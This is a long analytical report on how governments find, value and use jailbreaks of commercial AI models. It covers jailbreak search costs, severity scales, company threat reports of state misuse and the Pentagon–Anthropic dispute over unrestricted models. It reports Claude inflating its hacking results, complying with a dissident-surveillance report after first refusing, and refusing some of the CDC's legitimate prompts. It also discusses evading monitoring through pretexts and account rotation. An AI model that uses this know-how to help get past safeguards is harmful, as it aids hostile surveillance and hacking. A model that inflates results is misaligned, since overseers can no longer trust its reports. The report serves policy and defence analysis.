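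For most of a decade, Gleave thought attackers had the advantage. He now believes defenders have it when an attacker wants long, detailed help with something clearly harmful, because the attacker has to keep the model helping for thousands of words without triggering any of the monitors. He is much less optimistic about hacking, where harmful and legitimate requests look alike. He also expects attackers to put in more effort as models become more capable and so more worth breaking.

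### How long a weak model stays weak

An agency that plans to use the weakest model needs to know whether it will still be weak next year. Newer versions are not always safer. Grok 4.5 fixed the biological weaknesses of Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks on it overall.

Grok's next versions seem to have improved a lot. The security company F5 publishes a monthly index in which a higher score means a more secure model. In August, F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 had entered at the bottom of the ranking. In a later edition, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third with a score of 93.31. F5 uses different attacks from FAR.AI's, so Grok 4.7 might still fail FAR.AI's test. But the jump suggests that a developer can go from the bottom of a ranking to near the top within months.

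The safeguards on Google's newest models look stronger too, though still weaker than OpenAI's. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which takes its attacks from public competitions between human jailbreakers, measures the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In its November 2026 tests, that chance was 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once on Neon and a 51 percent chance on Astra. Real attackers may do better, since the tracker found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. An attempt can succeed without being a universal jailbreak, so these percentages can't be compared with FAR.AI's.

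A government can't rely on any particular model staying easy to jailbreak, but it needs only one that is capable enough and easy to jailbreak when it wants help.

### What a novice, an agency and a specialist team can expect

A novice who asks a model directly for harmful help gets almost none. FAR.AI asked four models 180 technical questions about weapons and hacking, repeating each question ten times without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. All four refused another 180 questions in which the harmful purpose was obvious.

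Copying a published attack works better than asking the model directly, but it is less reliable than it sounds. FAR.AI says a web search finds the building blocks of an attack in about fifteen minutes. Timm and colleagues still rewrote most of the ones they used, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of popular attacks. A novice with the finished toolkit could probably have jailbroken Grok 4.5 in July for a few hundred dollars. A novice without it mostly depends on someone else sharing a jailbreak that still works. Because of this risk, the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale grades how easy a jailbreak is to find separately from how easy it is to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

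A competent agency with programmers and a budget, but no experienced jailbreakers, could build its own toolkit. Once the toolkit works, the agency should expect to break the weakest of the leading closed models, probably within days. It could also jailbreak open-weight models. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one, so a less practised team might need a few days.

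This agency could well try every public method against the strongest closed models and find no jailbreak. Spending more on the same search might not help, though a state could easily afford it. At a hypothetical salary of $200,000 a year, three weeks of a specialist's time costs about $11,500, which is less than FAR.AI's $14,200. The difficulty is finding someone who can do the work in three weeks.

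A specialist team can expect to find a universal jailbreak in any current model. AISI has done so in hours or days with a company's help. The best estimate for a team without that help is Gleave's, which is weeks. He thinks current safeguards probably wouldn't stop a state willing to put in the effort.

Companies could make the search more expensive even for specialists. Gleave suggests requiring a deposit of, say, $500 before an account can use the newest model, so that every ban costs the attacker money. An attacker who lost 25 accounts before spending any of the deposits would lose $12,500. That would put off most novices, but a government could easily pay it.

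## What a jailbreak is worth to the government that has it

Two jailbreaks of the same model can differ enormously in value. One might produce a single paragraph of doubtful chemistry, while another gives its user almost all of the model's abilities, unrestricted, for weeks. The value depends mostly on how much of the model's ability survives the jailbreak, how many tasks the jailbreak covers, whether it keeps working through long agentic tasks, and how long it lasts before the company fixes the weakness or bans the account.

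### How much ability survives

A jailbroken model can still answer forbidden questions badly. Earlier research often found that models reasoned worse once a jailbreak had got past their refusals. More recent results suggest that skilled attackers can avoid most of this decline. The UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks left models nearly as accurate as similar models without safeguards, and those for GPT-5.6 didn't seem to lower that model's scores on hacking benchmarks.

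However, these results describe the jailbreaks that specialists keep. When AISI compared companies and types of request, it measured how long its experts took to find a jailbreak that preserved the model's accuracy. Its work therefore shows that experts can find such jailbreaks, but an average jailbreak may well reduce accuracy more. OpenAI's rule for the red teams that tested GPT-6 Astra was that a jailbreak must not make the model much worse at its task, which would be pointless if jailbreaks no longer did that.

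Even a small loss of accuracy matters in a long project. As an invented example, suppose a model gets each step of a task right 95 percent of the time, and a jailbreak lowers this to 90 percent. The chance of getting 20 steps right in a row falls from 36 percent to 12 percent.

A hostile government may also struggle to tell how much less capable its jailbroken model is than an unrestricted one. AISI can compare the two, but an outsider usually has no unrestricted model to test. Hackers can at least run the code they get to see whether it works, while a wrong instruction in biology may come to light only after weeks in a laboratory. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a jailbreak lower if only some of its outputs work and an expert has to pick them out.

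A jailbreak is worth no more than the model it unlocks, even if it preserves all of the model's capabilities. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller version, Terra, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but they couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by themselves. A perfect jailbreak of either would have had the same limit. But GPT-6.2 Astra hacked AISI's simulated company network, so an equally good jailbreak of that model would be worth much more.

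A jailbreak's value also depends on what the government's own staff can do. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20 percent of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54 percent of the model group would have. This is a big improvement for novices, although they might still fail to carry out a feasible protocol. A state with an established weapons programme already employs people who can write protocols, so it would gain less from the same answers.

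### How many tasks it covers

Broad jailbreaks are much harder to find than narrow ones. CNAS reports that by January 2026, more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak of one of Anthropic's defensive systems. The testers did find narrower ones. A government might therefore be able to get one particular answer from a model that it couldn't jailbreak broadly enough to support a whole campaign.

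A jailbreak can be very valuable to a government even if it produces only one answer. On Anthropic's draft scale, a technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but the company can raise the overall rating if the output is serious enough. Its example is a previously unknown, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. An intelligence agency could exploit such a flaw until the software's maker fixed it, even if the jailbreak never worked again. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* warns that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk subjects.

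A long project needs several kinds of help, though. A novice who gets help with four of five steps is stuck at the fifth. A government can often give the missing step to its own specialists or to an open-weight model, so a jailbreak's breadth is probably worth less to a well-staffed agency than to a novice.

Whether a jailbreak works across unrelated subjects matters even less to most agencies. A hacking unit gains nothing if its jailbreak also gets the model to answer questions about nerve agents.

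### Whether it holds through long agentic work

A jailbreak that works for one question may fail when the model has to use tools for hours. CNAS classifies jailbreaks by depth, meaning whether they work for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long agentic task. A shallow jailbreak can still give a capable team a useful starting point. AISI built its agentic jailbreak of Fable 5 by extending one that worked for single exchanges.

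The earlier example of a fifty-step task, in which a classifier blocks one step in twenty, also shows why depth and durability are connected. If the user can try each step up to three times and each try is independent, about 99 percent of tasks would finish, but each would leave two or three blocked requests in the company's logs. If the company banned accounts after 20 warnings, an account would last for seven or eight tasks. Real blocks are probably not independent, since a request that fails once is likely to fail again. Retries can still help the user finish a task, but each blocked try makes the company more likely to notice.

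OpenAI designed the safeguards on GPT-5.6 with this in mind. Some can stop an answer while the model is producing it, and others look for patterns across conversations. A jailbreak that defeats the filter on individual answers might still fail because the requests look suspicious together.

The tools and systems a model can reach also affect what an agentic jailbreak can do. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that companies should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the jailbreak technique. A government that sets up its own agent can choose the agent's tools and have it test thousands of possible flaws overnight, which saves far more staff time than a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

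### How long it lasts

Durability is the hardest of the four properties to estimate because companies don't seem to publish how long jailbreaks survive in normal use. Companies can act quickly once they know about a problem, as OpenAI did after CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent. But part of that attack used ordinary software flaws, which may be easier to repair than a jailbreak. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a fix and tests again.

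A hostile government won't report its own jailbreak, but the model's developer may find it anyway. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, a common type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it said it would keep searching afterward. If such a search had a 10 percent chance each week of finding a particular jailbreak (an invented figure), the jailbreak would have about a 35 percent chance of still being undiscovered after ten weeks and a 12 percent chance after twenty.

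Using a jailbreak shortens its life further, because every request gives the company's monitoring another chance to detect it. A government therefore has to choose between using the jailbreak heavily now and saving it for something important. If the government waits, the company may find the jailbreak or replace the model first.

If the company bans the government's account but hasn't worked out how the jailbreak works, the government can open another account and carry on. A patch stops the jailbreak on every account. A team that developed the jailbreak itself may then be able to find a variant, but a government that bought it without understanding it would have to go back to the seller.

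Some weaknesses take longer to fix. Anthropic's draft allows a higher severity rating when a jailbreak exploits a basic capability of the model and has no quick fix. Jailbreaks of open-weight models last indefinitely.

Even an undetected jailbreak loses value as open models improve. In December 2025, AISI, citing outside data, put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. If the gap is still about that size, a government that jailbreaks a new closed model gets a lead of less than a year over what it could download. That lead could be decisive for a hacking operation planned for next month, but it would do little for a five-year weapons project unless the government could also jailbreak each new generation of models.

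### Three scales for severity

CNAS, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum each proposed a way to grade jailbreaks in 2026. CNAS published its four axes in June, Anthropic a draft in early July, and the Forum version 1.0 of its framework in November. The three proposals overlap heavily but treat depth and durability differently.

| Property | CNAS | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
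| What the attacker gains | unlocks | capability gain | capability gain |
| Range of tasks | universality | breadth of capability gain | capability scope |
| Long agentic work | depth | no separate score | no separate score |
| Effort needed to use it | partly under diffusion | ease of weaponization | ease of deployment |
| Ease of obtaining it | diffusion | discoverability | ease of discovery |
| Lack of a quick fix | no separate axis | can raise the final level | no separate score |

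CNAS designed its axes for a government that has to assess a jailbreak in any subject, including biology, but it doesn't turn them into a score. The two industry scales produce a score but cover only hacking, so a jailbreak that helped someone make a pathogen would get no score on either.

The sum of Anthropic's four scores gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. This is a sensible precaution for a company grading its own product, although Anthropic still decides the four scores.

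The draft also separates hacking skill from skill with language models. Capability gain concerns hacking skill, so a jailbreak that speeds up experts scores higher than one that only helps beginners. Ease of weaponization concerns the skill with language models needed to use the jailbreak. A jailbreak could be valuable to expert hackers but so awkward that only an experienced jailbreaker could use it.

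The Forum gives each of its four factors a score from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood, and the total gives a rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, the ends of the four scales mean roughly the following:

| Factor | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | nothing beyond existing models and tools | about as capable as a model without safeguards |
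| Capability scope | one action or target | at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
| Ease of deployment | an expert must steer it throughout | a novice can start an automated task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | anyone can look it up |

Capability gain is the most important factor, and it limits how far the other factors can raise or lower a jailbreak's severity. If a jailbreak offers nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, high scores on the other factors can't make it serious. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps flood a website with traffic until it goes down. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new unless the resulting attack is better than the ones for sale.

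The top score for capability gain, a 3, makes sense only for a model that is more capable than what attackers can already use. An old, weak model might work exactly as well with a jailbreak as it would without safeguards, but still offer nothing new. Since existing tools set the baseline, such a jailbreak should presumably get a 0.

### Scoring two invented jailbreaks

Suppose the narrow jailbreak works for one hacking task against one type of target and gives the same result as a free tool. A beginner can follow the instructions, which are on a public forum. Suppose the universal jailbreak, by contrast, works for finding vulnerabilities and, separately, for writing malware. It preserves nearly all the ability of a model that is well ahead of other tools, and it lets a novice start long automated tasks. A team with privileged access found it at great expense and has kept it secret.

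| Factor | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak, secret | Universal jailbreak, leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Simple total | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Simply adding up the scores rates the narrow jailbreak two-thirds as bad as the secret universal one, which is far too high. The Forum's special rule for capability gain corrects this by keeping a jailbreak with a gain of 0 at the bottom of the scale, where ordinary measures such as the company's usage policies should be enough to deal with it. Anthropic's draft has a more direct rule with the same effect, since a gain of zero ends the scoring and the jailbreak is rated informational.

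The universal jailbreak belongs near the top of the severity scale, and a leak would raise its total from 9 to 12 without changing how it works. A leak makes it more dangerous to the public because many more people can use it. But a government that wants to keep using it will probably lose it, because the company will probably learn of the jailbreak and block it. Severity scales measure the risk to everyone else, so they don't show what a jailbreak is worth to its owner. Being easier to discover makes a jailbreak more severe but less valuable to the government that has it.

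Ease of deployment is also a poor guide to a jailbreak's value to a government. A jailbreak that needs an expert to steer it would score 0 on ease of deployment, but a government with such an expert could still use it effectively.

### What each government needs

A government tester needs evidence that the jailbreak preserves the model's ability and works on enough tasks to matter. The tester should also try the jailbreak on long agentic tasks, because a model that resists it there may be much safer than its results on single questions suggest. The jailbreak only has to work until the company has reproduced it. After that, the tester wants it to stop working as soon as possible.

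An agency that is a paying customer mainly needs a jailbreak to be reliable. It can't build a routine service on one that might fail after the next update, even if the jailbreak preserves all of the model's ability. The jailbreak may not need to work on many kinds of requests, since the safeguards may block only one part of the agency's work. If jailbreaks don't last, the agency has a strong reason to negotiate for different safeguards.

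A hostile government looking for one valuable software flaw can make do with a narrow jailbreak that works for an afternoon. For a long hacking campaign, it needs a capable model, a jailbreak that keeps working through agentic tasks, and enough time before the company notices. In either case, the jailbreak is worth the effort and the risk of exposure only if the jailbroken model is better than an open-weight model the government could run in private.

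A regulator needs to know about these properties even if it doesn't want to use the jailbreak itself. Capability gain should carry the most weight in its assessment, followed by how easily other people could get and use the jailbreak. CNAS wants the response to match the assessment, ranging from patching a single jailbreak, to restricting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off public access. A government that can't measure the gain can't tell which of these is proportionate, and in the Fable 5 case the government and Anthropic disagreed about that. The Forum's scale won't settle such disputes yet, because the Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 while it collects comments.

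## How hostile states have used commercial models

Most public evidence of what hostile governments do with commercial models comes from AI companies' own threat reports, which describe users the companies have caught. These reports leave little doubt that states have got past safeguards, but they do not show that states can do so reliably for the requests companies guard against best, or that hostile states have specialist jailbreaking teams.

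### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the most detailed case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a hacking campaign that ran largely on Claude Code, its programming agent. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

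The operators chose the targets and built software that passed tasks to many copies of Claude at once. Claude mapped networks, found and exploited vulnerabilities, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

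Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, which at times reached several operations per second. The human operators still made the most important decisions. They also had to check Claude's results, because it often exaggerated its findings, claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery.

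The operators got Claude to take part by misleading it about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic doesn't describe any more advanced jailbreak. The group put its technical effort into connecting Claude to hacking tools, most of which were standard and open-source.

The deception worked long enough for GTG-1002 to launch the campaign, but Anthropic's systems eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for hacking, so an attacker would probably face stronger safeguards on Fable 5 than GTG-1002 did.

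### What critics doubted

Critics objected that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that security companies usually release with these reports, such as IP addresses, domain names and malware fingerprints. Without them, other organisations couldn't search their own networks for the same group. Anthropic didn't publish its evidence for blaming China either, so outsiders couldn't check the attribution. Even the missing traces might not have shown who was responsible, because many hackers use the same standard tools.

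Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story. Its report argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defenders, who are potential customers. But admitting that its product helped break into government agencies is embarrassing, and the details about Claude's mistakes make the campaign sound less impressive.

Later reports make this style of attack more believable, though they don't confirm who was behind GTG-1002. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a suspected Chinese group using AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents searched for vulnerabilities and checked them with little human oversight.

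### What state-linked users wanted in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers accounts the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most capable state-linked hackers it describes are a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and kept rebuilding the malware until it went undetected. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

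This case has more outside support than GTG-1002. Anthropic says its attribution fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group, and Microsoft had described one of the methods, spreading malware through hotel Wi-Fi, in July. For many of its 2026 cases, Anthropic also published the kind of technical traces that critics said were missing in 2025.

Much of the other state-linked use resembled office work. Chinese police and state security offices used Claude to write regular reports on dissidents. Iranian propaganda institutions used it to plan campaigns, and a user Anthropic links to United Arab Emirates officials used it to run an influence operation about the war in Sudan. In Mali, a consultant to the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards.

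Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a similar mixture. Malicious users most often want help with research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do. But a North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test code that exploits them. The Chinese group APT27 used Google's Gemini to speed up work on a tool that probably helped it hide where its attacks came from. Users from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia made political propaganda, though Google had not found any of it in circulation.

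Many of these tasks wouldn't need a jailbreak. Summarising news about a dissident looks much like summarising news about anyone else, and debugging surveillance software looks like debugging other software. The number of state-linked users in these reports is therefore higher than the number who defeated a safeguard.

### How often the models refused

Neither company gives an overall refusal rate for state-linked users. Anthropic does describe what Claude refused in several cases.

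| Users, as Anthropic describes them | Purpose | What Claude refused |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian hacker | malware and phishing pages aimed at Iranians | nine in ten openly malicious requests, but less consistent when the purpose was harder to see |
| Iranian domestic security units | surveillance of Iranians | explicit profiling and propaganda, but not many of the requests for surveillance software |
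| Chinese police and state security | monitoring of dissidents and petitioners | one report at first, which it produced after further prompting; nothing in another case over many sessions |
| Probable contractor for Chinese state security | recruiting informants to report on Uyghur fighters in Syria | covert interrogation and large-scale creation of fake personas |
| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | content for a radio station | naming real people as militants so that the authorities would act against them |

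Claude mostly refused openly malicious requests, but the nine-in-ten refusal rate covers only those requests and comes from a single Iranian user. That user still got help with a program that recorded victims' keystrokes and took screenshots. Refusing openly malicious requests does little good if the user can get the same help by asking less openly.

In the Chinese case, Claude first refused to write the report, then wrote it. The report listed ten private citizens whom the authorities should "control". Its suggestions included summoning people for coercive questioning and stopping them from filing petitions.

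Google also found state-linked hackers using false pretexts, a method its Threat Intelligence Group calls simple. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that groups from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea all misused Gemini during 2025 despite Google's efforts to prevent it. Since two competing companies describe state-linked users getting past safeguards with simple methods, the claim that this happens doesn't depend on the disputed details of GTG-1002.

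TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* quotes Google as saying in February 2026 that it had not seen "direct attacks on frontier models" by advanced persistent threats, the industry's name for skilled and usually state-backed hackers. In a May report, Google added that attackers had "not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities" for bypassing the core security of these models, but it was discussing attacks on the software around them. The same report describes users getting Gemini past its safeguards with false stories, so "core security" presumably doesn't include refusals.

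### Whether states can break the strongest safeguards

The state-linked users in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is only weak evidence that the safeguards on Fable 5 stopped states, because the model came out in June 2026 and the report covers activity only through August, which gave attackers less than three months to try it. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it noticed.

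Biology is a better test because companies have guarded against misuse there for longer. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a funding application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer then began sending such requests to a competitor's more permissive model.

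In a second case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, among Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger models would have blocked this work. Anthropic judges that most of the help was clerical. It doesn't claim that the scientists in either case intended harm.

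Other sensitive research went ahead because the safeguards didn't cover it. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to write a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory on how poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The proposal focused on weakening a virus. In two more cases, one explicitly state-supported, researchers used Claude to design or modify toxins. The classifier rarely interfered because Anthropic had designed it to catch known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these projects explored new compounds that might become medicines or poisons.

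Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, had a similar experience when it tried to get Fable to solve hacking challenges so that it could train its own model on the answers. Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful, and Zhipu's staff eventually switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Zhipu isn't a government, but it has skilled engineers, and in another campaign it used 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days.

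In these cases, determined users who encountered the strongest safeguards switched to a weaker model or to a subject the safeguards didn't cover. None of the reports describes a state repeatedly getting forbidden answers on the subjects a model's safeguards protect most strongly. A hostile state might still be able to do so, because AISI's specialists have broken safeguards of this kind many times.

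### Whether hostile states keep specialist jailbreakers

The threat reports don't identify a team of specialist jailbreakers in any hostile state, though a government can employ one, as Britain does at AISI. The closest example inside a government is a manual on using AI that a local Chinese state security bureau wrote for its staff, which included a ready-made prompt. The manual could spread a simple method through an office, but writing it didn't take a specialist.

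Another group in Anthropic's report shows that hacking skill is different from jailbreaking skill. Two of the group's members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The group set up AI agents to search for unknown flaws in network equipment, and one of these workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic calls this espionage and says that some of the information the group collected matched the state's intelligence priorities, but it doesn't say that a government employed the group. It also doesn't describe any unusual talent for getting past Claude's safeguards.

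The best evidence of organised work on bypassing safeguards comes from a commercial AI lab. It sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract the model's private reasoning. Most attempts failed, but the lab reused the successful methods in a larger campaign. This resembles FAR.AI's automated search, with about eight times as many attempts. However, the lab wanted to copy Claude's reasoning, which is a different problem from getting forbidden help with a weapon or a hack. A government with influence over such a lab could perhaps borrow its staff, but the report contains no evidence that any government did.

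No hostile specialist team appears in the reports, perhaps because a good team would be harder to catch. It may also be that few states have built one, because simple pretexts work well enough on the models they use. If so, better safeguards would give governments more reason to hire specialists.

### What monitoring adds when the model complies

In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic stopped the campaign even though Claude had complied with the requests. Each task looked legitimate by itself, but the company's account monitoring could detect the pattern across them.

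A spy agency caught using an American company's model can lose its accounts and also expose its targets, tools and mistakes, because its use of the model leaves a record on the company's systems. Anthropic's report describes Iranian propagandists who hid their location but named their institutions and roles in their conversations with Claude. Once a company finds such a record, it can warn the victims and pass the information to the agency's opponents.

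Bans are a weaker defence. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, but the operator regained access within days. Google Threat Intelligence Group found one Chinese group trying to register accounts automatically and another using tools that combine accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Bans achieve more when they come quickly. If a company takes *T* days to ban each new account and the attacker takes *R* days to replace it, the attacker has access for *T*/(*T* + *R*) of the time. If replacing an account takes three days, the attacker has access 82 percent of the time when the company takes 14 days to ban it, and 25 percent when the company takes one day. Fast bans could therefore seriously disrupt a long hacking campaign even if the attacker never runs out of accounts.

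Monitoring also has gaps. Some business customers have agreements that the AI company won't keep their conversations, and the biology platform hid its requests behind a service with such an agreement. An attacker who steals a legitimate customer's access can make their own activity look like that customer's.

A ban can't undo work the user has already finished. The Malian surveillance system runs on local computers with local AI models, so banning the consultant who built it stopped him from using Claude to develop it further but didn't shut it down.

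### What the detected cases leave out

The users whom companies catch are probably less careful than the ones they miss. Suppose 80 careless and 20 careful state groups use a model. If the company catches half of the careless groups and one in twenty of the careful ones, its report will describe 40 careless groups and one careful one. Careful groups would then make up a fifth of the users but only about one in 40 of the reported cases. The real proportions are unknown, but this is why a report full of simple pretexts doesn't rule out more skilled attackers.

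Each company also sees only what a group does with its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose other providers or open-source models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Companies then choose which detected cases to report. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, so its report can't show how common state misuse is.

Anthropic has high confidence that the Iranian surveillance units worked for domestic security agencies, but low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security ran the operation against Uyghurs, so the evidence does not establish both as state operations.

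Publicising a dramatic case can make an AI company look vigilant and strengthen its arguments for regulation or for restrictions on foreign competitors, but customers and regulators may lose confidence if its safeguards seem weak. Anthropic's admissions that Claude complied after first refusing and that a banned operator soon returned are fairly credible because they make the company look bad. Its finding that no state-linked group misused Fable makes its newest product look good, and outsiders can't check that finding without the company's logs.

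Outsiders sometimes find misuse that a company has missed. Anthropic discovered the Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The researchers could find the operation because its output was on the radio. A government that uses a model to study a virus or look for software flaws may leave no public trace.

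## How a government can get an unrestricted model without a jailbreak

Instead of jailbreaking a public model, a government can ask the company for a version with fewer safeguards, pressure the company to supply one, download an open-weight model, or steal a closed one. A jailbreak is worth the effort only if these options fail or take too long.

### Asking the company

Government testers already get models with safeguards switched off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of both models and GPT-5.6 Sol with their cyber safeguards disabled. The models had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. With the safeguards on, a model could have failed because it lacked the skill or because a classifier stopped it. Disabling them rules out the second explanation, but the results then don't show how the public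 versions would perform.

Testers outside government can also get unrestricted models. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its restrictions. But companies provide these versions for evaluation, so an agency that used one for a real hacking operation would presumably break its agreement and get no more of them.

Agencies that want to use a model in their work need a different arrangement. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security users. The fullest public description is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the dispute described below. Claude Gov's monitoring only records a risk score for each prompt and can't block anything, unlike the public Claude's classifiers. Anthropic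 can't see the scores.

The usage policy is looser too. By January 2026 it let the Pentagon use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. A military hacker could therefore ask Claude Gov, with Anthropic's permission, for help that the classifiers on the company's public models would probably block. The policy still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

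An agency may only need to tell the developer that it has the wrong version of the model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. Because the agency had a legitimate need and Anthropic was willing to meet it, a jailbreak would have been a slower and less reliable way to get the same answers.

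This route is slow at first. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support top-secret work. Its July 2025 agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. Later models can arrive much faster. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, extended access to government partners and committed substantial resources to related security work at no cost to national security customers. News reports cited by the California court said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it by about mid-April, while another part of the government was fighting the company in court.

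### The Pentagon demands "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon was discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and it told Anthropic to replace every usage restriction with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to drop the last two bans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, the company objected to the word "lawful". It believed that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out.

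The Pentagon's complaint was mostly about who decides how the military can use a model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department's other vendors would never have a veto over it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An army has good reason to dislike that arrangement even if the supplier always grants the exception. However, the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

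In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" language go into all of the department's AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since calling Anthropic a supply chain risk implies that Claude is too dangerous for the Pentagon to use, while compelling the company to provide it implies that the Pentagon can't do without it.

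Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

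None of this got the Pentagon an unrestricted Claude, and the designation left it without Claude at all once the phase-out ended. But it had other suppliers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, reports that other leading AI companies had already accepted the department's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had also accepted them for classified work. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, though its published terms still rule out some uses. A large customer that can't get one supplier to change its terms can often find another, which takes less effort than a jailbreak if the second company's model is good enough.

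### What the courts have decided

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts on March 9. The courts have reached opposite results, largely because the statutes define a supply chain risk differently.

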